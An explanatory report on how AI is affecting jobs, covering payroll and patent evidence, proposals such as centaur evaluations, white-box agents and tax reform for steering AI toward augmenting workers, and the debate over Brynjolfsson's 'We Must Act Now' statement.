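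Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay started from the premise that machines could not take over a whole occupation because some tasks suited machine learning badly. Epoch's results fit that premise, but for a different reason. Current models can attempt nearly everything on Epoch's list, but the quality of their work is too low. This protection is less durable because quality keeps improving. The Remote Labor Index tracks the share of real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, that AI completes at least as well as a paid professional did. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result rose from 2.5 percent when the index began to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5. Most projects remain out of reach, but employers can hire fewer people before AI is able to do a whole job.

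### Young workers in American payrolls

Brynjolfsson has found a drop in hiring in payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning the extent to which language models could do their tasks, and tracked employment by age. Their November 2025 version reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

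Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no widespread loss of jobs in their August 2026 update, which covers a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

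The headline figures of 16 and 19 percent are not directly comparable, because the 16 percent figure came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to each firm. The 19 percent figure is based on a simpler measure, by which the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations. These findings only partly fit the essay's account of replacement, because Brynjolfsson predicted lower wages as well as less demand for workers. Employers may be slow to cut pay, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The records also cannot show whether the people who kept their jobs have lost bargaining power.

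To test whether replacement drives the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which links conversations with the AI model Claude to the tasks of each occupation. Claude itself sorts the conversations by type of use. Use counts as automating if the user hands over a task and takes the result, or only passes back error messages. It counts as augmenting if the user works through drafts with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check finished work. The researchers then estimated how employment changed in occupations with more of each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant. The table gives the change in employment, in percentage points, associated with a one standard deviation increase in each kind of use.

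| Age | Automating use, March 2025 logs | Augmenting use, March 2025 logs | Automating use, later logs | Augmenting use, later logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 | −8.4 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

Young workers' employment losses are still associated with automating use in the later logs, which run from September 2025 to April 2026 and include businesses that build Claude into their own software. The figures for the two younger groups are statistically distinguishable from zero only for automating use, and those for the two older groups only for augmenting use. Augmenting use is therefore associated with modest gains for experienced workers, but there is no sign that it helps beginners find work.

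This is the best evidence so far for Brynjolfsson's distinction, but the logs record the form of a conversation, not its effect on demand for workers. A shopkeeper who learns from Claude how to build a website counts as an augmenting user, even if a web designer loses a customer. Handing Claude a tedious test counts as automation, though it may give a programmer more time for work that only a programmer can do. The logs also cover only one company's users and date from 2025 and 2026, after much of the change in employment had happened. Firms with few junior staff may hand more whole tasks to Claude because they have nobody else to do them.

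Factors other than AI could explain part of the gap. Employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. If AI replaces knowledge that colleges teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education, or their job prospects in ways unrelated to AI, the 9-point figure is closer to the truth. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and had been losing ground since 2020. But they had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022 and then kept falling, so a return to normal does not explain the later decline.

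The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The gaps are similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Young people whom ADP's mostly large clients did not hire may have found similar work at firms outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

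Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. This resembles the American pattern, but total headcount showed no discernible fall. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was holding it back.

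### Eight decades of patents

Usage logs mostly record how people apply AI to existing work, while Brynjolfsson expects the largest gains from new products and new kinds of work. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller looked for these in American jobs and patents from 1940 to 2018 for their study *New Frontiers* (2024). The essay's estimate of how many people work in occupations created since 1940 comes from an early version of that study. They also measured automation and augmentation independently for each occupation, which tests whether economists can separate the two.

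The four economists measured automation by looking for patents whose text resembled descriptions of workers' tasks. They measured augmentation by looking for patents whose text resembled the detailed job titles in the Census Bureau's occupational index, which indicate what an occupation produces or what services it provides. For example, a patent for a machine that sews seams would resemble the description of a sewing worker's tasks. A patent for a solar panel would resemble the title of an electrician who installs solar panels, though the panel does none of the electrician's work. They identified new work from titles that the Census Bureau added to the index over the decades.

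Occupations with more automating patents usually had more augmenting patents too, so the labour market did not divide neatly into jobs that technology replaces and jobs that it helps. This supports Agrawal and colleagues, and Brynjolfsson's own remark that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation.

Yet occupations with more augmenting patents gained more new job titles and demand for their workers rose, while automating patents slowed the arrival of new titles and reduced demand for workers. This is strong evidence against Gonçalves's suggestion that the distinction between augmentation and automation is too vague to be useful, because two measures of the same thing would not have moved employment in opposite directions. Automation also reduced demand for labour more after 1980 than before, while augmentation did not increase it any more than before. That is roughly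 the imbalance that worries Brynjolfsson, although it began long before language models.

The result is less useful to an official who wants to favour one kind of invention, because the official has to judge a new project in advance. The economists could compare patents with decades of job descriptions and then see what happened to employment. The study also follows only the occupations that a patent resembles, so it can miss gains elsewhere, such as those of the eBay sellers who exported more thanks to machine translation. It does not measure whether an invention imitates people, and an automating patent may describe a loom that works nothing like a weaver. The study therefore supports Brynjolfsson's worry about replacing workers but does not show that human-like designs are the cause.

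## Proposals to steer AI and the case against them

Steering means changing incentives, research goals or rules so that developers build more of one kind of technology than another. Since 2022, economists and computer scientists have turned Brynjolfsson's broad requests into specific proposals, though few people have tried them on AI.

### Tests that score people and AI together

Developers improve what benchmarks measure, and most benchmarks measure a model working alone. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) therefore propose centaur evaluations, which score a person and an AI working on a task together. They expect these tests to draw research towards AI that augments people and to measure qualities such as helpfulness directly.

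The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows its scoring from the economics of production:

Y = f(K, L).

Y is the team's score, L is minutes of human time, and K is the computing budget, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). A full test compares the team's score with those of the person working alone, f(0, L), and the AI working alone, f(K, 0). It can also estimate how much one more minute of human time adds to the score, which an employer would want to know before paying for it.

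In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on programming. Forty-five computer science students and recent graduates each did two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, with an hour per task. Copilot also attempted 450 tasks without human help. In the table, every failed attempt counts as a full hour.

| | Tasks passed | Average time | Tokens per task |
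|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 60 minutes | 0.5 million |
| People alone | 18.89% | 53 minutes | none |
| People with AI | 31.11% | 47 minutes | 2.2 million |

The AI's near-zero score was to be expected, because Luo and colleagues kept a type of task only if the main model solved at most 5 percent of trial versions and every other model at most 10 percent. They also built in tedious work that would slow down an unaided person. The result shows that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone on some tasks, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are at work. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers expect later ones to manage some of the tasks alone.

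The study took at most about 150 hours of participants' time, which is modest for one comparison, but a leaderboard would take far more. People using AI made only 90 attempts, so their true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22.5 to 41.3 percent. Researchers would need roughly 1,400 attempts with each model, by the usual statistical standards, to distinguish a model whose users pass 31 percent of tasks from one whose users pass 36 percent, and they would have to repeat the test for each new version.

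In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose testing in three stages to keep costs down. Developers would screen models with ordinary benchmarks, refine them with AI systems that simulate users, and recruit real people only for systems close to release. They admit that simulated users probably show too little of real people's fatigue, bias and variety. The Stanford lab says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

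Even a cheap centaur evaluation might not favour augmentation, because a model that did everything while the person watched could get the highest team score. A test could instead reward the person's contribution, f(K, L) − f(K, 0), but a developer could raise that difference by making the AI worse on its own. The blog post *Cyborg evals* suggests using such results to forecast full automation, by tracking how close AI alone comes to the score of a person with AI. An employer could use the same numbers to decide when to stop hiring.

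Building a good team of people and AI is also hard. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 percent of 3,957 questions about topics such as deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. But people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had AI assistance, and automatic methods for choosing between the human and AI answers did no better on average than the better of the two alone.

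### Agents that people can inspect

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), economist Gabriel Unger of Brynjolfsson's Stanford lab and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue for changing what developers build as well as how they test it. They think computer science treats automation as the natural goal of AI, partly for economic reasons and partly because of the field's culture.

Developers usually judge an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, by its final output. Unger and Narayanan propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a user can change the work before it is finished. They also want faster agents, because if each answer took 20 minutes, people might delegate work to an agent but could hardly have a conversation with it.

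Programming is the closest thing to a trial so far. Coding agents write source code, which engineers can read and edit, because developers trained them on public archives that record how people built and revised software. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without those archives, in which agents produce only finished programs that no person can read. They think such agents would replace engineers instead of amplifying their abilities. This is plausible, but readable work does not guarantee anyone a job, since an employer needs fewer reviewers if they rarely find anything to change.

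To build similar agents for law or medicine, developers would need records of how lawyers and doctors work, including their drafts and false starts. According to Unger and Narayanan, the data company Mercor and the technology company Meta are already gathering such records, often to automate the work. Whoever owns the records would also gain the expert's knowledge, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local managers to lose control in this way. A white-box agent could therefore help a lawyer while collecting the material for replacing her, unless she has some say over how the firm uses the records.

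### Taxes on workers and machines

Brynjolfsson illustrated the tax bias with two imaginary ventures. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated its size from the taxes firms face when choosing between a worker and a machine. They put the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts.

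A tax gap of this size can make a firm choose the more wasteful method. If tax takes 30 percent of what an employer pays, a worker who would do a job for $70 costs $100. An untaxed machine that does the same job for $90 is cheaper for the firm, although it uses $20 more in real resources. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best one in their model would raise employment by about 4 percent and labour's share of income by about 0.8 percentage points. These gains are modest compared with the changes Brynjolfsson fears, and they are model estimates rather than observed results of a reform.

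American policy has since moved the other way. The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it, but the deduction began to shrink in 2023. In July 2025, Congress permanently restored the full deduction and also let firms deduct domestic research costs immediately.

Suppose a firm that pays 21 percent corporate tax buys a $100 machine, which brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. Deducting the full price immediately saves the firm $21, so the machine costs it $79. After tax, the firm keeps $86.90 of the $110, a 10 percent return on its $79. It would have earned the same 10 percent without any corporate tax, so the tax doesn't discourage the purchase. Firms can deduct wages immediately too, but wages are also subject to payroll tax and the worker's income tax. The 2025 law gave workers temporary deductions for some tips and overtime but left the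 payroll tax in place.

The deduction applies equally to a robot that replaces a welder and to a tool that helps one. If Congress abolished it, firms would buy fewer of both. A cut in payroll tax would make workers cheaper to employ without making useful tools more expensive, though the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

### Governments as customers, funders and regulators

Equal tax treatment of workers and machines is one of nine policy directions in Acemoglu and colleagues' 2026 paper on pro-worker AI. The table lists the other eight.

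| Policy | What it would change | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Public money would favour AI that supports nurses, teachers and other staff | Federal incentives spread electronic records from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all in under a decade |
| AI expertise in government | A federal advisory unit would help agencies set goals for AI | Agencies lack the necessary staff |
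| Research grants | More research would go into how people and AI can work well together | The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024 |
| Prizes | Developers would compete for public money instead of building to a specification | The US defence research agency DARPA uses this model |
| Competition policy | Start-ups would depend less on selling to dominant AI firms | Dominant firms still shape what start-ups build |
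| Worker voice | Unions and other groups would influence how firms use AI, including for surveillance | Workers as a group have little say |
| Rights over expertise | Workers and creators would have more control over AI trained on their work | Current law offers little protection |
| Looser licensing | Nurses and paralegals with AI could do more of what doctors and lawyers do | The American Medical Association has resisted a wider role for nurse practitioners for decades |

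The government has the most leverage in health care and education. In 2023 public insurance paid for 43 percent of America's $4.9 trillion in health spending, and public money covers about 92 percent of school spending. An agency could use this leverage without classifying every AI product, for example by paying for care that a nurse practitioner provides with the help of AI. The hospital programme shows that federal money can spread a technology quickly. It is weaker evidence that officials can recognise a technology that makes workers more valuable, because the programme did not require them to.

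Some of the policies also conflict. Rights over expertise would protect people who already have a scarce skill, while looser licensing would expose them to new competitors. Agrawal and colleagues recommend something close to a tool that lets nurses do doctors' work. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' classification, such a tool is expertise-levelling, which is not clearly pro-worker.

### Steering or redistributing afterwards

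Instead of steering AI, a government could let firms choose the most productive technology and redistribute the gains through taxes and benefits. Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz compare the two approaches in *Steering Technological Progress* (2025) and find that the case for steering is stronger when governments redistribute less efficiently.

Suppose one technology would produce $120, with $40 going to workers and $80 to owners, and another would produce $115, with $55 going to workers and $60 to owners. If transfers cost nothing, the first is better. The government can move $15 from owners to workers, who then have the same $55 as under the second technology, while owners have $65 instead of $60. But taxes discourage effort and investment. If owners lose $1.50 for each dollar that reaches workers, the transfer leaves owners with $57.50, and the second technology is better.

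Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering at first becomes more useful as machines make labour less valuable, because workers have more to lose. Past a certain point the benefit declines, because when people's work adds little to output, making it slightly more productive does little for their incomes. The best policy then relies more on redistribution. This fits Restrepo's model, in which output would barely fall if people stopped working.

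The calculation assumes a government that wants to help workers. Brynjolfsson doubts that workers could count on such a government once they lost their bargaining power, which gives him a reason to steer AI even if transfers are cheap. But a government controlled by owners would be no more willing to steer AI than to redistribute. The argument for steering is therefore strongest while employers still need most people's work.

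### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson took the case for steering AI to a wider public with a three-paragraph statement, "We Must Act Now". It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI "in a direction that complements humans".

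Brynjolfsson organised the statement with Korinek, his critic Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, according to the launch announcement, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios counted nearly 2,000 signatories two days later (*Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). Some signatories have ties to the companies they propose to steer. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed (Lichtenberg, *We are driving in the fog*, 2026), and Korinek was on leave from his university to lead a research group at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, 2026).

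Agrawal could take part without giving up his criticism of the essay because the statement's standard for AI is its effects on people. In the launch announcement, he commented on redesigning political and economic systems but did not say which human skills researchers should avoid copying.

Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's friend and co-author, refused to sign the open letter. Brynjolfsson thanks him in the 2022 essay for conversations that inspired its core ideas. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) agrees that AI will transform the economy and that economists should study how. He objects to the clause about steering AI. He calls such steering "upstream governance", meaning that officials would act on AI's effects before knowing what they are.

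McAfee thinks the harm may be small. He points out that advertised software jobs have increased, unemployment among younger workers is fairly low, median income is still rising, and firms that adopt AI are adding staff faster than those that use it little. Existing institutions might also cope, and new rules might do damage. He doubts that many people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments would still think it was a good idea. In his own version of the statement, he promises major gains in living standards and asks leaders to build the capacity to respond quickly when problems appear.

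McAfee's employment figures are compatible with the relative decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, since people who cannot find work in one occupation may find it in another. But the figures are a reason not to treat that decline as proof of a general crisis.

Korinek gave the best short reply to McAfee in the launch announcement, though he was not addressing him. He argued that societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity but may have only a few years with AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". McAfee's plan needs institutions that can act quickly, and one of his readers objected that Congress had done nothing in more than a decade about social media's harm to children.

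Governments already steer AI through taxes and what they buy. An official can remove a tax advantage for machines without predicting what AI will do, so McAfee's objection is a weak argument against that reform. It is a much stronger argument against having officials pick promising AI projects.

The economist John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a similar complaint more bluntly. According to Axios, he is glad that nobody steered the steam engine and says the people who steered nuclear power "destroyed it". Acemoglu, who signed, replied to critics in general that AI needs redirecting because the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is already an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work.

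Other economists held back from signing because the statement named no policies. The blogger Noah Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, asked what the actions would be. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished the post, asked who would steer and where they wanted to go. The vague wording helped attract signatures from left and right, but it also means the signatures don't show support for a payroll tax cut, centaur evaluations or any other particular measure.

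### Whether anyone can choose the direction

McAfee and Cochrane think steering would be unwise, while Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI meant to take over people's work, doubts that it is possible. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), the company argues that technologies appear once the knowledge they depend on exists. As evidence, it notes that inventors have often made the same discovery at about the same time, and that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same tools. It expects that if one laboratory refuses to automate a job, another will do it. It also argues that once AI can do the whole job more cheaply, firms that still pay a person to work alongside it will lose business to firms that do not, and countries that hold back will fall behind.

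Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument deserves an answer. Simultaneous discovery shows that stopping one inventor seldom stops an invention, but not which useful ideas inventors will work on or in what order. There is good evidence that incentives affect both. Walker Hanlon found in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) that British inventors turned to machines that could process Indian cotton when the American Civil War cut Britain off from its usual supply. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) that carmakers facing higher fuel prices, including taxes, patented more clean technology and less combustion-engine technology. Their finding supports Brynjolfsson's comparison between a tax on carbon and a change in the relative tax on labour.

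Competition also rewards profit, which is not always the same as efficiency. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms sometimes automate to weaken well-paid workers' bargaining position, even when this lowers productivity. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the economy spends $25 to free up work worth $20. A government could raise productivity by discouraging this purchase.

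These replies work better against the claim that nobody can influence the path of technology than against the claim about where that path ends. In the cotton and car examples, inventors chose among technologies that all had a market, so the examples don't show that a tax can keep people employed once a machine can do all their work at a small fraction of the cost. A payroll tax cut could offset a cost difference of 10 or 20 percent, but not one of 99 percent.

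International competition also limits steering, more in some industries than in others. A software company that employs more people than its foreign rivals may lose customers to them. Schools and hospitals mostly serve people nearby, often with public money, so a government can ask them to use AI alongside their staff without losing the work to another country.
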